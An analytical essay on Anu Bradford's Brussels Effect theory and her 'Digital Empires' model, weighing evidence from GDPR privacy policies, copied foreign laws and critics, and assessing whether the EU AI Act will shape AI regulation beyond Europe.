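# Anu Bradford on the Brussels Effect and European Regulation of AI

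## Who is Anu Bradford, and how does the Brussels Effect work?

Anu Bradford is a Finnish-born legal scholar at Columbia Law School. In 2012 she coined the term "Brussels Effect" for the European Union's power to regulate global markets by regulating its own. When the EU passes a rule for things sold to Europeans, foreign companies comply because they want European customers. Some of them follow the same rule everywhere because following one standard is cheaper than following several, so the EU doesn't need treaties or threats to spread its rules. Bradford has since compared how the US, China and the EU regulate technology, and has made forecasts about the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. Her forecasts rely on the mechanism she described in 2012, and most of the evidence about that mechanism comes from chemicals, mergers, food and privacy.

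Bradford earned her first law degree at the University of Helsinki in 2000 and finished a doctorate at Harvard Law School in 2007. She taught at the University of Chicago from 2008 and moved in 2012 to Columbia, where she directs the European Legal Studies Center. She had earlier worked at the Finnish parliament, the European Parliament and the Brussels office of the law firm Cleary Gottlieb, according to Columbia Law School's *Anu Bradford Analyzes 'The Brussels Effect' in Her Groundbreaking New Book*. She describes herself as "a proud European", and on the day Britain left the EU she called Brexit "a tragic policy blunder".

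The theory dates from December 2012, when Bradford argued in *The Brussels Effect*, an article for the *Northwestern University Law Review*, that observers had deeply underestimated the EU's global power. She published a shorter version for economists, *Exporting Standards*, in 2014, and a book with Oxford University Press, also called *The Brussels Effect*, in 2020. The core argument hardly changed, which Patrin (2021), in a largely admiring review titled *Anu Bradford, The Brussels Effect*, counts as perhaps the book's main weakness. The book added case studies (competition law, the digital economy, consumer safety, the environment), a defence of the effect against its critics, and a chapter on what might end it.

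### Five conditions

Economists had long worried about a "race to the bottom", in which countries relax their rules to keep businesses from leaving. In the 1990s David Vogel of the University of California, Berkeley, described the reverse, in which a big state with strict rules can raise standards elsewhere, and named it the California Effect. Bradford thought nobody had explained, beyond anecdotes, when this happens. She proposed five conditions that must all be met.

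The Brussels Effect requires a large market, judged by how much a company sells there compared with what it could sell elsewhere, so the EU's influence varies by industry. For example, an EU directive on recyclable parts and toxic metals in cars had almost no effect on American manufacturers, who sold virtually no cars in Europe, but Japanese and Korean manufacturers with a strong European business adjusted to it.

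A large market gives a jurisdiction little global influence without regulatory capacity, meaning officials who can write competent rules and have the legal power to fine offenders or bar them from the market. Bradford used this condition to explain why fast-growing Asian economies did not yet set global standards, and why the EU has little influence over corporate tax, where its member states have kept the power.

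A jurisdiction also needs the political will to write strict rules. A company that faces a strict rule and a lax one can usually satisfy both by obeying the strict one, so lax rules do not spread this way. Until the 1980s, the United States had the tougher consumer and environmental standards, and European firms adjusted to them. Then the EU overtook it, partly because European regulators are allowed to act on a plausible risk before anyone has quantified it. Bradford said in Global Finance's *How the European Union Rules the World* that American deregulation only increased the EU's relative influence. When two jurisdictions are each stricter on a different point, a company that cannot separate its markets has to follow the stricter rule on each, so it faces tougher requirements overall than either jurisdiction imposes.

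The rule must apply to an inelastic target, meaning one that cannot easily move away to escape it, such as consumers. Capital can move, so a European tax on financial transactions could push trading to other financial centres.

Those four conditions give the EU power over what foreign companies do in Europe, but they don't explain why a company would change what it does elsewhere. Bradford explains this with a fifth condition, non-divisibility. It holds when making separate versions for separate markets is legally or technically impossible, or costs more than following the strictest rule everywhere. Bradford told an interviewer in *The European Union in a globalised world* (2021) that this condition "does the most analytical work in the theory".

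Mergers are an example of legal indivisibility, because two companies cannot merge in one country and stay separate in another. In 2001 the European Commission, the EU's executive, blocked General Electric's $42 billion purchase of Honeywell, even though both companies were American and the American authorities had allowed the deal. As an example of technical indivisibility, Bradford wrote in 2014 that Google could not easily isolate the data it collected in Europe and so had to adjust its operations worldwide. Economic indivisibility comes from economies of scale. After the EU passed REACH, its regulation on chemicals, Dow announced that all its production would comply wherever it was sold, and Estée Lauder came to use a single safety standard for 95 percent of its output.

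With genetically modified crops, the obstacles to producing separately for each market are partly technical and partly economic. An American farmer who wants to grow one variety for Europe and another for home needs separate fields, equipment, storage and shipping containers, plus a way to stop pollen from drifting, so some farmers grow only what the EU approves.

Many products and practices are easy to vary by market, though. A company can pay European wages in Europe and lower ones elsewhere. Film distributors sold DVDs with regional codes. Food makers often tailor products to local tastes anyway, as Patrin notes from the book's case studies, so an EU food rule may change only what Europeans eat. Technical obstacles may not last, because, as Bradford saw, a strict rule gives companies a reason to invent ways of separating their markets.

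### When one rule is cheaper than two

The economic version of the argument comes down to a comparison. Suppose a company has already decided that Europe is worth the cost of compliance. Let *D* be the yearly cost of running two versions, *C* the added cost of applying the EU rule outside the EU, and *R* the revenue it would lose there by doing so. The company extends the rule worldwide when

*D* > *C* + *R*.

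In this invented example, a photo-sharing service is subject to a new EU privacy law with two main requirements. Users must be able to download and delete their data, and the service must ask permission before it targets advertising at them.

| Invented yearly figures | Download and delete | Permission for targeted ads |
|---|---|---|
| Running two versions (*D*) | €5 million | €20 million |
| Applying the rule outside the EU (*C*) | €2 million | €10 million |
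| Revenue lost outside the EU (*R*) | €0 | €50 million |
| Cheaper choice | One version worldwide | Two versions |

So the same company, under the same law, applies one requirement to all its users and the other only to Europeans. If European and American data sat in a single advertising system and separating them cost €80 million a year, asking everyone for permission would be cheaper. Bad publicity could have the same result. If American anger over Europeans' better treatment cost the service €45 million, splitting users would cost €65 million in all, compared with €60 million for one rule. The company would then choose one rule because of customers' opinion, even though the technology would have allowed a split.

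Bradford uses the term *de facto* Brussels Effect for cases where companies follow an EU rule outside the EU although no law there requires it. The *de jure* Brussels Effect is the adoption of EU-style laws by other governments. In her original account, the *de facto* effect leads to the *de jure* effect because exporters that have already paid to meet the EU rule lobby their home governments for the same rule, so that rivals who sell only at home must pay too.

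### The GDPR as a test

The General Data Protection Regulation, or GDPR, has applied since May 2018. Companies need a legal ground, such as consent, to process personal data. People can see, correct and delete what a company holds on them, and fines run up to 4 percent of worldwide turnover. American companies are legally required to follow the GDPR when they target people in Europe, while the Brussels Effect concerns whether they extend the same protections to Americans.

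The prospects look mixed on the comparison above. Websites routinely detect a visitor's location, which keeps *D* low, and limits on data use can reduce advertising income, which makes *R* high. The book nonetheless treats privacy as a field where the de facto effect is especially strong, and Google and Facebook seemed to confirm this in spring 2018, when both announced new privacy policies for users everywhere.

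Jens Frankenreiter (2022) tested whether they were typical in *Cost-Based California Effects*. He collected the privacy policies of 693 websites: 357 of the most visited in the United States and, for comparison, 336 aimed at German and British users. He took roughly one copy of each policy a week from November 2017 to October 2019, almost 70,000 in total. He used software to measure each policy's length, the amount of new text in each version and how much GDPR vocabulary it used. He also coded a sample by hand to see who had actually received which rights.

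A large share of the American services rewrote their policies around May 2018, but only a small minority gave Americans what the GDPR gives Europeans. Amazon had shown much the same policy on its American, British and German sites, but on May 22 it changed only the European ones. WhatsApp posted a long account of GDPR rights on its German site and did not change its American policy until 2020. Pinterest showed everyone the same text, but it gave only users in Europe the rights to access, correct and delete data. Even Facebook was less uniform than it seemed, because Europeans had to switch facial recognition on, while for many Americans it was already on.

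Frankenreiter concludes that the cost of treating users differently explains little, even among the companies that did apply one standard worldwide. Facebook made its announcement during the scandal over Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained Facebook users' data. In an article for ProMarket, Frankenreiter asks whether Facebook mainly wanted to calm consumers and regulators. Bradford counts reputation among the reasons for a single standard, but it is much less dependable than cost because it works only while customers care.

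Privacy policies state only what companies promise, so the study cannot show how they handle data in practice. Evidence on what companies do gives Bradford more support. Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues (2020) followed more than 110,000 websites for 18 months and counted their connections to outside technology providers, through which much personal data leaks. Websites reduced those connections after the GDPR took effect, including sites that served non-European audiences and had no duty to comply. The two findings are broadly compatible, because a site rebuilt once can easily serve everybody, while a right to delete data, or to refuse its use, can be limited to one region. But the stronger claim, that websites cannot afford to treat regions differently, does not hold. The Brussels Effect in privacy is real but partial, and it is weakest in the enforceable rights that people usually have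 in mind when they say the GDPR went global.

### Governments that copy

Legislatures have followed the GDPR more closely than companies have. Most African countries have adopted data protection policies influenced by the GDPR, according to *The Brussels effect in Africa* by Ferracane, van der Marel and González Ugarte. Switzerland brought its privacy law into line with the GDPR in 2023.

These laws may have little to do with companies, so they do not clearly support Bradford's theory. Greenleaf argues in *EU AI Act* that the GDPR's spread through foreign legislatures is separate from the market mechanism that was her real innovation. The EU makes it easier to send personal data to countries whose protection it judges adequate, which gives governments their own reason to copy the GDPR. Bradford herself came to describe broader causes: EU laws are detailed, they exist in many languages, and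 a country with few expert regulators can borrow the work of a better-staffed one. Copying a law also does not guarantee that practice will change. *Automated Boilerplate* (2025), a study of Swiss privacy policies, notes that there is little evidence on what copied laws achieve.

Technical standards offer a different measure. In an article forthcoming in the *Journal of World Trade*, Lucian Cernat and Hannah Preuss examined the notices that African governments send to the World Trade Organization when their technical rules depart from international standards. Claussen (2026) reports the results in *International Regulatory Geopolitics*. For telecommunications equipment, more than half of the notices drew on variations of international standards and 34 percent drew on African standards. For construction materials, African standards led with 42 percent, followed by European standards with 26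 percent. Cernat and Preuss conclude that the EU is ahead of China in these two sectors.

Europe is ahead of China, but in telecommunications less than 16 percent is left for Europe, China and everyone else together, and in construction local standards are well ahead of European ones. This influence is more modest than the "regulatory hegemony" Bradford describes. The study also covers only governments, so it doesn't show whether any factory changed its production. Notices of this sort would also not capture influence exercised inside the international standards bodies, a possibility that Claussen raises for the United States and that applies equally to Europe.

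### Cost, protectionism, imperialism

Strict rules cost money, and if they spread, people who never voted for them pay. A reviewer of the book for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, complained in 2020 that European rules make foreign consumers pay higher prices for supposed benefits, a trade they would not have chosen themselves. Bradford grants that there are costs and that they fall unevenly. As Patrin summarises her reply, the effect follows from global markets whether or not the benefits exceed the costs. That is a fair description of how rules spread, but it does not answer someone who thinks the rule was a bad one, and the 2014 article openly set aside the question of whether strict standards are desirable.

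Bradford has a better answer to the charge of protectionism. She argues that if the EU used competition law to shelter its own companies, they should have gained from its cases against American technology firms, but the winners were usually other American companies, some of which had filed the complaints. The Cato Institute more or less concedes this for technology, where it thinks regulation hurts small European innovators most. It points instead to protectionism in farming, citing subsidies and the ban on hormone-treated beef.

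Bradford responded in 2014 to the charge of "regulatory imperialism" by saying that the EU coerces nobody and that its influence abroad was largely an accident of building a single market at home. She had qualified the second claim by 2021, saying that the effect had been unintended "for a long time" but that EU institutions had since become aware of its uses. Whether the first claim holds depends on what one means by coercion, because she also writes of "involuntary incentives" and of companies that would prefer another rule. Bradford admits in her book that Americans cannot vote out the European officials whose decisions affect them. Patrin, who is otherwise friendly to her argument, thinks she is too relaxed about this, because the EU exports its own democratic weaknesses along with its rules.

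Frankenreiter's distinction matters here because a company forced to apply the EU rule in America by the cost of running two versions may do so even when it and its American customers would both prefer the local rule. If the company extends the rule because customers like it, nobody has much to complain about. The charge against the mechanism Bradford described therefore weakens if the mechanism itself is weak. Critics have also moved on to legislation. ITIF's *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South* (2026), from another Washington think tank, objects to poorer countries adopting EU-style digital laws, and a defence based on the free choices of multinational companies does not answer that objection.

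### What she thought could end it

The book's closing chapter, *The Future of the Brussels Effect* (2020), lists the dangers to the effect: Brexit, the decline of international cooperation, the rise of China, and technology that makes customised production easier. Elsewhere Bradford adds populism, since anti-EU parties might take powers back from Brussels or block new rules.

She expected the effect to survive most of this. Brexit would shrink the EU's market by about 15 percent, but British firms would keep following EU rules because 45 percent of British exports went to Europe. Populists fight over prominent issues and tend to leave technical regulation alone. Bradford argued that China would need richer consumers before it wanted strict protective rules, and that its economy depended on exports, whereas importers set the standards. Foreign governments worried her least. In 2014 she had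 called them "passive spectators" because a country that dislikes a strict EU rule gains nothing by writing a stricter one, and sanctions could restrain the EU only imperfectly.

Technology could weaken the Brussels Effect by making non-divisibility, the condition on which everything else depends, less common. In 2021 Bradford named 3D printing and geo-blocking (varying what a website offers by the visitor's location) as developments that could do this, though she doubted they would matter in the immediate future. Amazon and WhatsApp had already split their privacy policies by region in spring 2018, almost two years before her book came out.

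## What are the three digital empires, and what do they fight over?

Bradford's 2023 book *Digital Empires* gives foreign governments a much larger role than her account of the Brussels Effect does. She argues that the United States, China and the EU each regulate technology according to their own view of how markets, the state and individuals should relate, and that each spreads its approach abroad. She calls them "digital empires", comparing them to the informal empires of the twentieth century, which influenced foreign societies through economic, military and cultural power without annexing them.

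### Three ways to regulate technology

The United States has a market-driven model that emphasizes free speech, an open internet and strong incentives to innovate, with little role for the government beyond protecting national security. Its defenders argue that government intervention makes markets less efficient and threatens individual liberty. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act is typical of this approach because it largely frees platforms from liability for what their users post. Bradford credits the model with Silicon Valley's innovations, but she thinks it has put privacy and democracy at risk.

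China has a state-driven model that aims for technological dominance and political control. For years the government subsidised its technology companies and regulated them lightly, and in return they censored and monitored their users on its behalf. Markets mattered too, since American venture capital helped build China's largest technology companies. China has a data protection law modelled on the GDPR, but with exceptions for state surveillance, as Bradford points out in Groupe d'études géopolitiques' *The Battle for the Soul of the Digital Economy* (2023).

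The EU has a rights-driven model, in which governments are supposed to protect fundamental rights and democratic institutions and ensure that the gains from technology are fairly shared. Lawmakers weigh free speech against other rights, such as dignity and privacy. The state has a large role, as it does in China, but the rules are meant to protect people from the state as well as from companies. Governments can depart from this model in practice. Aziz Huq, in *The Geopolitics of Digital Regulation*, his 2025 review of the book, highlights Bradford's observation that Greece, Hungary and Spain have used spyware against political opponents.

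Bradford can accept such exceptions because her labels describe tendencies. Each government has some market-driven, state-driven and rights-driven policies, and its label describes which kind it tends to favor when its aims conflict. A single counterexample is therefore unlikely to refute a label. But the labels are useful only if these tendencies last, and American policy has since tested whether they do.

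### Why the world does not split into three blocs

Each empire exports something different. The United States exports the private power of its companies, such as Facebook, which has about three billion users in almost 200 countries. China exports infrastructure, such as 5G networks, data centres, undersea cables and urban surveillance systems, through its Digital Silk Road programme. Chinese suppliers then maintain and update these systems, and a country that wants to switch suppliers has to pay to replace them. The EU exports its rules through the Brussels Effect.

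A country can therefore be influenced by all three empires at once. Its citizens might use Facebook over a Chinese-built network while a law based on the GDPR governs their data. This is why Bradford describes the empires' influence as layered, and she thinks most countries will not have to join one camp.

India shows how governments pick and choose among the empires' rules and technology. Bradford describes its privacy law as close to the GDPR, with added rules on keeping data in the country that resemble China's. Julie Cohen writes in *Who's Rulin' Who?* (2024), a review of the book for Lawfare, that India has more Facebook subscribers than the United States. But India has banned more than 300 Chinese apps and repeatedly declined to join the Digital Silk Road.

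The layers do not remove all competition, because some European companies also sell infrastructure. Nokia and Ericsson offer alternatives to the 5G networks of China's Huawei, but they depend on support from Finland and Sweden, which cannot match China's funding. Bradford thinks the EU would have to pool its financing and diplomacy to compete.

### Europe's "digital constitution"

Bradford (2023) gives the fullest account of the European model in *Europe's Digital Constitution*, an article for the *Virginia Journal of International Law*. She uses "constitution" loosely to mean a body of ordinary laws that together express a few commitments. In a short version for Verfassungsblog (2023), she lists these commitments as fundamental rights, democracy, fairness and redistribution, along with respect for the rule of law.

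The article opens with a Twitter exchange that Winship (2024) retells in the review *Techno-Rights*. When Elon Musk bought the company, he wrote "the bird is freed", and a European commissioner replied that in Europe the bird would "fly by our rules". Bradford sees two kinds of distrust in this exchange. Americans tend to worry that governments do not understand technology, while Europeans worry that technology companies do not understand democracy and fundamental rights. Winship quotes this passage with approval.

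The EU adopted two laws in 2022 that put these values into practice. The Digital Services Act, or DSA, governs how platforms handle what their users post. The EU had previously relied mostly on voluntary codes, such as a 2016 code on hate speech that several large technology companies signed. The DSA imposes binding duties. The heaviest fall on very large platforms, which must prepare for "systemic risks" such as election interference and give authorities and researchers more information about how their services work. The DSA mainly reflects the commitments to rights and democracy.

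The Digital Markets Act (DMA) is about fairness and redistributing power from the largest platforms to their users and smaller rivals. Under ordinary competition law, the European Commission has to build a case after the harm has begun. That can take a decade, and a small rival may not survive that long. The DMA instead sets duties in advance for "gatekeepers", the platforms that other businesses depend on to reach customers. For example, Google has to let Android users choose a browser from a list, whereas before it could make its own the default.

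In *Digital Empires: A Conversation with Anu Bradford* (Hendrix, 2023), Bradford explains that both laws respond to failings of the GDPR. Complying with the GDPR cost small companies relatively more than large ones, which strengthened the large companies it was supposed to restrain. Those companies could also treat fines as a cost of doing business in Europe. The new laws therefore demand most from the biggest companies and require them to change their products.

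Most of those companies are American, and critics suspect protectionism. Bradford replies on Verfassungsblog that protectionism is at best a very incomplete explanation of European digital law. She has acknowledged some protectionism, however. In her interview with Groupe d'études géopolitiques, she said that after Brexit France had nudged the EU towards subsidies, export controls and investment restrictions, a strategy that reminded her of China's. She also warned that the Brussels Effect could spread protectionism as easily as it spreads privacy protections.

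### Horizontal and vertical battles

Bradford calls a conflict between the digital powers a horizontal battle. Her main example is the contest between the United States and China over semiconductors. Washington has worked with Japan and important European manufacturers to keep China from buying the advanced chips that artificial intelligence needs, and it also restricts investment in Chinese technology. Bradford doubts that the two economies will separate completely, because neither could affordably rebuild the supply chain at home. She notes that Apple alone uses 187 suppliers in 28 countries.

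A vertical battle is a conflict between a government and technology companies. China began one in late 2020 against companies including Alibaba and Tencent. Within months, regulators issued new antitrust guidelines and limited what data mobile apps could collect, and the legislature passed a strict data security law. Bradford thinks the government wanted to reduce inequality and respond to public anger, and also to regain control of companies that had become powerful enough to threaten it.

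Battles between governments and companies can turn into battles between governments. European attempts to tax American technology companies led to negotiations between governments over a tax treaty. More recently, American companies have described European rules on online content as censorship, and the Trump administration has taken up their complaint. Tuchtfeld (2025), in *It's Worth to Look Beyond the Empires*, sees vertical battles becoming horizontal ones. Di Stefano (2025) goes further, arguing that the companies use rivalry between the empires to win their own fights with regulators.

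Rivalry with China also gives Washington a reason not to regulate American technology companies, because it hopes to beat China with the technology they build. Bradford made this argument in *Platform Strategies 2025 Closing Keynote*, a talk from October 2025, where she called the companies a "weapon" that regulation would weaken. Yet in the same talk she said that a federal privacy law and robust regulation of AI would not undermine American technological supremacy. The two statements are consistent only if the first describes what American officials fear, rather than a sound reason to avoid regulation. She had described it that way in 2023, when she said the government held back "for fear of stifling" innovation.

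Domestic institutions also matter, and Bradford wrote about them with Eileen Li and Matthew Waxman in *How Domestic Institutions Shape the Global Tech War*, a 2025 article in the *Harvard National Security Journal*. In interviews and talks, she describes how the systems differ. Congress is polarised and heavily lobbied, so President Biden had to act on AI by executive order, and much of his order was voluntary. The EU can pass laws, but each has to satisfy governments that disagree about security, privacy and industrial policy. Bradford thinks these compromises make EU laws easier for other countries to adapt. Chinese companies cannot challenge their government in independent courts, so the party can enforce a rule whenever it decides to.

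American companies can challenge their government in court, and they have sometimes refused to give it users' data. Tuchtfeld regards this as a useful check on the state, but one that has disappeared as the companies have sided with President Trump. The public may therefore not gain every time a government wins a vertical battle, because people who fear surveillance may need the company to win.

### From "Europe's hour" to China's

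In 2023 Bradford thought the American model was in decline at home and abroad. As evidence, she noted that in summer 2021 Apple, Amazon, Google and Meta faced more than seventy antitrust investigations around the world, over fifty of them opened in the previous two years. She hoped the United States would move closer to Europe and join it in leading the democracies against China's "digital authoritarianism". Huq finds this less novel than it appears, and calls it "the Cold War cliché of democracy versus the dictators with hashtags".

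Two years later, she told her keynote audience that until quite recently she might have called this "Europe's hour". Asked which approach would win, she answered that the Chinese model was "actually winning". The biggest change was in Washington, where the Trump administration had allied itself with the technology companies and was withdrawing from the international bodies that discuss regulation, leaving China more room to lead them. Bradford has since written that she never predicted such a fundamental political change. Wentker and Tuchtfeld (2025), in *Digital Empires – A Review Symposium*, say the book presents geopolitics "through the lens of the Biden presidency".

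Bradford also gave two reasons for China's appeal. The first is that Chinese equipment is good and affordable, and developing countries often have no other offer. The second is that China has shown that a country can innovate without political freedom, so governments no longer have to choose between growth and control. Bradford, who believes strongly in democracy, called this painful to admit.

However, Bradford counts two different developments as "winning". One is that some governments want Chinese methods of surveillance and censorship. The other is that Western governments are using export controls, subsidies and investment restrictions, which she describes as playing "Beijing's game". These policies are state-driven, but rivals might adopt them under pressure even if nobody admired China. Buying a cheap Chinese network doesn't commit a country to Chinese ideas about government either.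 There is much stronger evidence that hopes for a transatlantic alliance have collapsed than that the world is converting to China's model.

Europe's other difficulty is enforcement. Bradford warned in the book that weak enforcement could make a European victory "a hollow one". In the keynote she gave the example of the Irish data protection authority, which supervises most of the American technology giants because their European headquarters are in Ireland. She said the authority's budget when the GDPR took effect was $9 million, which the American technology companies based in Dublin make every ten minutes.

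That rate comes to roughly $470 billion a year, so she is presumably counting their worldwide revenue. The comparison is little help in estimating what good enforcement would cost, because a regulator needs enough lawyers and engineers for its cases, and that number does not rise in proportion to the companies' sales. The structure of the GDPR may matter more, since it made one small country's authority responsible for companies that the whole continent uses. The DMA and DSA partly correct this by having the Commission supervise the largest platforms. Bradford called the two laws a "big test case" in 2023, and in late 2025 she still thought Europeans had a hard time enforcing their digital rules.

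### Do similar laws mean that Europe is in charge?

Much of the case for Europe's influence depends on other countries having adopted similar policies. Huq objects that democracies might simply be regulating technology more than before, in ways that owe little to Brussels, rather than copying particular EU laws. The similarity would show that Europe leads only if they were copying. Huq expects some common solutions but no "European hegemony", and thinks the conflict between the United States and China will confine agreement to less important questions.

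The antitrust investigations of 2021 don't clearly show European influence, because many governments had complaints about the same four companies and could have acted on them without a European example. Bradford says only that these countries were embracing the European model, "if not directly imitating" it. The cases against Google are better evidence, because Russia, Brazil, Turkey, South Korea and Japan pursued very similar ones after the EU began investigating the company in 2010.

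A law that looks European may work differently. Bradford treats California's privacy law as strongly influenced by the GDPR, but Cohen points out that Californians have to opt out of data sharing and have no enforceable right to limit the collection of their data. Europe also isn't always first. Singapore published a framework for governing AI in January 2019, two years before the EU proposed the AI Act. Huq is right that resemblance alone proves little, but some countries clearly did copy the GDPR, so European influence has to be judged law by law. Bradford commented on a draft of Huq's review but does not appear to have answered it in print.

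Cohen's own objection is that platforms can vary their services by region at relatively low cost, whereas Apple adopted the USB-C connector worldwide after the EU required it. Cohen reported in April 2024 that gatekeepers were introducing the DMA's changes for European users only. Bradford nevertheless told an audience in 2025 that all the leading American technology companies use the GDPR as their global privacy policy. Frankenreiter had earlier found that Amazon and WhatsApp did not.

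The DSA may have more effect abroad, because information is harder to confine to one region than a product feature is. If European researchers discover how a platform's algorithm spreads falsehoods, Americans can read the findings too. Bradford adds that the DSA can have this effect only if the company does not build a separate algorithm for Europe.

Cohen also doubts that individual rights can control systems that learn from whole populations. A system set to ignore race may still infer it from other data, and a company can use what similar people reveal to guess what one person withholds. This objection is strong against a law that depends on individuals to assert their rights, but weaker against the DSA, which requires platforms to deal with risks to society whether or not anyone complains.

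### Are there only three?

Tuchtfeld's review appeared in ZaöRV (2025), the *Heidelberg Journal of International Law*, as part of a symposium on the book. He thinks Bradford overlooks Brazil and India. In Brazil, judges have led the fight with technology companies. When X, formerly Twitter, blocked posts only inside the country, Justice Alexandre de Moraes ordered it to remove them worldwide, and the Supreme Court later banned X in Brazil for ignoring removal orders. India has built the India Stack, a set of open standards and software for digital identity and payments that both public services and businesses can use. The European projects EuroStack and Deutschland-Stack now use it as a reference.

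Bradford told Hendrix in 2023 that India was not a fourth empire because its companies, technologies and rules had little presence abroad. In *Digital Empires: A Response to Book Reviews*, her reply to Tuchtfeld in the same symposium, she agrees that Brazil and India deserve more attention and says she limited herself to three jurisdictions partly for lack of time. But she is "not yet prepared" to say that either has a comparable global reach. That seems fair, since a few European projects inspired by the India Stack show much less global reach than Facebook's three billion users.

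Cohen's criticism is harder to answer, because it concerns the categories more than the number of empires. Cohen says India combines a concern for privacy and inclusion with government control of online speech and a lively private technology sector, so none of the three labels fits it well. Bradford would say that India selects elements from each empire, but that makes Indian policy a mixture of other people's ideas. Huq has a similar complaint about Africa, whose countries appear in the book mainly as places where China exerts power.

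Smaller powers could also matter by acting together. Reichman and Purnhagen, writing in ZaöRV, point to a set of cross-border privacy rules that the United States supports along with Japan, Canada, Mexico, Singapore and others. These rules cover most, but not all, of what the GDPR requires. If the purchasing power of markets with looser rules came to rival Europe's, they argue, the EU would face pressure to relax its own rules. Companies would also have less reason to apply EU rules everywhere.

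## Will the EU AI Act set the rules for the rest of the world?

Bradford wrote in *Digital Empires* that artificial intelligence "may well be the next frontier of the Brussels Effect". She finished the book before the EU adopted the AI Act, and Crum (2025) points out in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* that it doesn't mention ChatGPT or any other large language model. The Act has since become law, and most large American AI developers have signed a European code for their models. It is much less clear that they treat anyone outside Europe differently because of it, and few governments have copied the law.

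### What the Act requires, and of whom

The AI Act sorts uses of AI by risk. It bans a few, such as social scoring, which means rating people by their behaviour and treating them worse as a result. Most of its duties apply to "high-risk" systems, such as, in the European Commission's examples, those that assess whether somebody can get a job, a home loan or a certain medical treatment. Providers must document these systems, manage their risks, keep logs and make human oversight possible. The duties for chatbots are lighter, mainly to tell people that they are dealing with a machine, and there are hardly any for most other AI. The EU has postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to the Washington Examiner's *Europe wrote the AI rulebook Washington is arguing about*.

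Separate duties cover general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots. Their providers must document them, publish a summary of the training data and have a policy for respecting copyright. The Act classes the most powerful models as posing "systemic risk", and their providers must also test them for dangerous capabilities, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025.

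Under Article 2, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2 Scope*, the Act covers anyone who places an AI system or a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are based. It also covers organisations in the EU that use AI systems, and foreign providers and users if the system's output "is used in the Union". The Act's preamble, quoted in a legal note on JD Supra, gives the example of a European company that hires a foreign contractor, sends it data and gets back the output of a high-risk AI system. The contractor has to comply even though nobody sold the system in Europe.

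Nagrath (2026) complains in *The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation* that the Act's burden falls largely on American companies because they are the leading suppliers of AI to the EU. But an American company that follows the Act when it serves Europeans is only obeying a law that binds it, and Greenleaf warns against grouping this kind of legal reach with voluntary adoption.

### Bradford's forecasts

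In a June 2023 essay for *Foreign Affairs*, when the Act was still a draft, Bradford expected many governments to find the American approach to AI too permissive and the Chinese one too restrictive, which left Europe as a "Goldilocks" alternative. She thought Europe could shape AI even if no other government followed it, because companies would standardise their products on its rules. She noted that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had threatened in May 2023 to pull ChatGPT out of the EU but withdrew the threat within days.

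In one example, Bradford wrote that the Act would bind developers who train algorithms on European data, even outside Europe, and that they could escape it only by developing new algorithms without that data. Article 2 contains no such trigger. A company could train a model on German newspapers, offer it only in the United States and have no obligations under the AI Act, though copyright or privacy law might still apply. The Act does cover a model trained without European text once its provider offers it in the EU. The preamble gives an example in which data leaves Europe, but the Act applies there because the output comes back. The Commission's original 2021 proposal had similar triggers, so later amendments don't explain the mistake.

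The mistake makes the Act's reach look more automatic than it is. If training on European data were enough to bring a model under the Act, almost every large model in the world would be covered. Under the actual rule, a developer can comply everywhere, make a separate version for Europe, or stay out of Europe.

The essay also gave three reasons why Washington might come to regulate AI. Public support was growing, and prominent AI developers such as Altman and Geoffrey Hinton also favored regulation. American officials might prefer to write rules jointly with the EU than to have the EU regulate the American market on its own. And both the US and the EU worried about China's influence. But Bradford also wrote that rivalry with China, a dysfunctional Congress and lobbying by technology companies could prevent American regulation.

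Concern about China moved Washington further from Brussels, although Bradford had expected it to bring them closer. Mok recounts in *Is There Still a Brussels Effect for Artificial Intelligence?* that President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on the first day of his second term, and in July 2025 published a plan to beat China by removing regulatory barriers.

In August 2025 Bradford wrote about the subject again in a New York Times essay, which The Salt Lake Tribune reprinted as *Trump wants to let A.I. run wild. This might stop him*. She no longer expected help from Washington, but she argued that Trump could remove rules at home but not abroad, and that the Brussels Effect "could at least partly hold" for AI. This claim is more cautious than the one in her book, and closer to what others had concluded by applying her theory to the Act in detail.

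### Which AI products are hard to split?

*The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) is the most thorough attempt to answer this question. It asks which AI products meet Bradford's condition of non-divisibility, meaning that a company would rather sell one version everywhere than maintain two. That depends on how early in development the European version has to differ. If a company must change something fundamental at the start, which the paper calls "early forking", it may have to maintain two sets of technology in parallel, which gives it a reason to sell a single version.

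Suppose a European rule barred companies from training AI models on a certain kind of data. A company that wanted to keep using the data elsewhere would need two models. If the second model cost €100 million and the data earned only €20 million outside Europe, the company would train one model that followed the European rule and use it everywhere. But the Act bans most systems that infer employees' emotions at work. A company that sells such a feature can switch it off for European customers at very little cost and leave it on for everyone else.

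Duties that affect how a company builds or tests a model should spread more easily than limits on what customers do with it. The copyright duty is a good candidate because it affects what a model is trained on. However, developers shape much of a model's behaviour after the expensive initial training, through further training and standing instructions, which are cheaper to vary by region. A company can also keep a product out of Europe, as Meta did in 2024 when its licence for the image-reading versions of Llama 3.2 excluded people and companies based in the EU.

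Siegmann and Anderljung estimated that high-risk systems made up 5 to 15 percent of the EU's AI market. They thought a de facto effect was particularly likely for medical devices, some software for managing workers and some legal technology. They thought it was less likely for credit scoring and government systems, which companies already adapt to each country. They also expected some requirements, including risk management, record-keeping and cybersecurity, to spread better than others.

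Alex Engler was more doubtful in Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact*, also from 2022. He expected a clear effect on AI inside manufactured goods, because a factory saves money by running one production line. But he thought Europe would not write even those rules alone, since European standards bodies work closely with international ones, where foreign companies and governments have a say. For software, he distinguished between connected platforms and local systems. LinkedIn's recommendation algorithms learn from a worldwide network of users, so LinkedIn would struggle to change them for Europe alone. A developer that builds hiring software for separate clients already makes different models for different jobs and languages. It might keep logs for all of them, because the code is easy to reuse, and pay for human oversight only where the law requires it.

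The two forecasts come closest to disagreeing about software for managing workers. Siegmann and Anderljung expected some of it to follow EU rules outside the EU. Engler could imagine that too, since a multinational employer wants one system for all its offices, but he thought the vendor might instead charge more for use in Europe. Nobody can settle this yet, because the relevant duties do not apply until December 2027.

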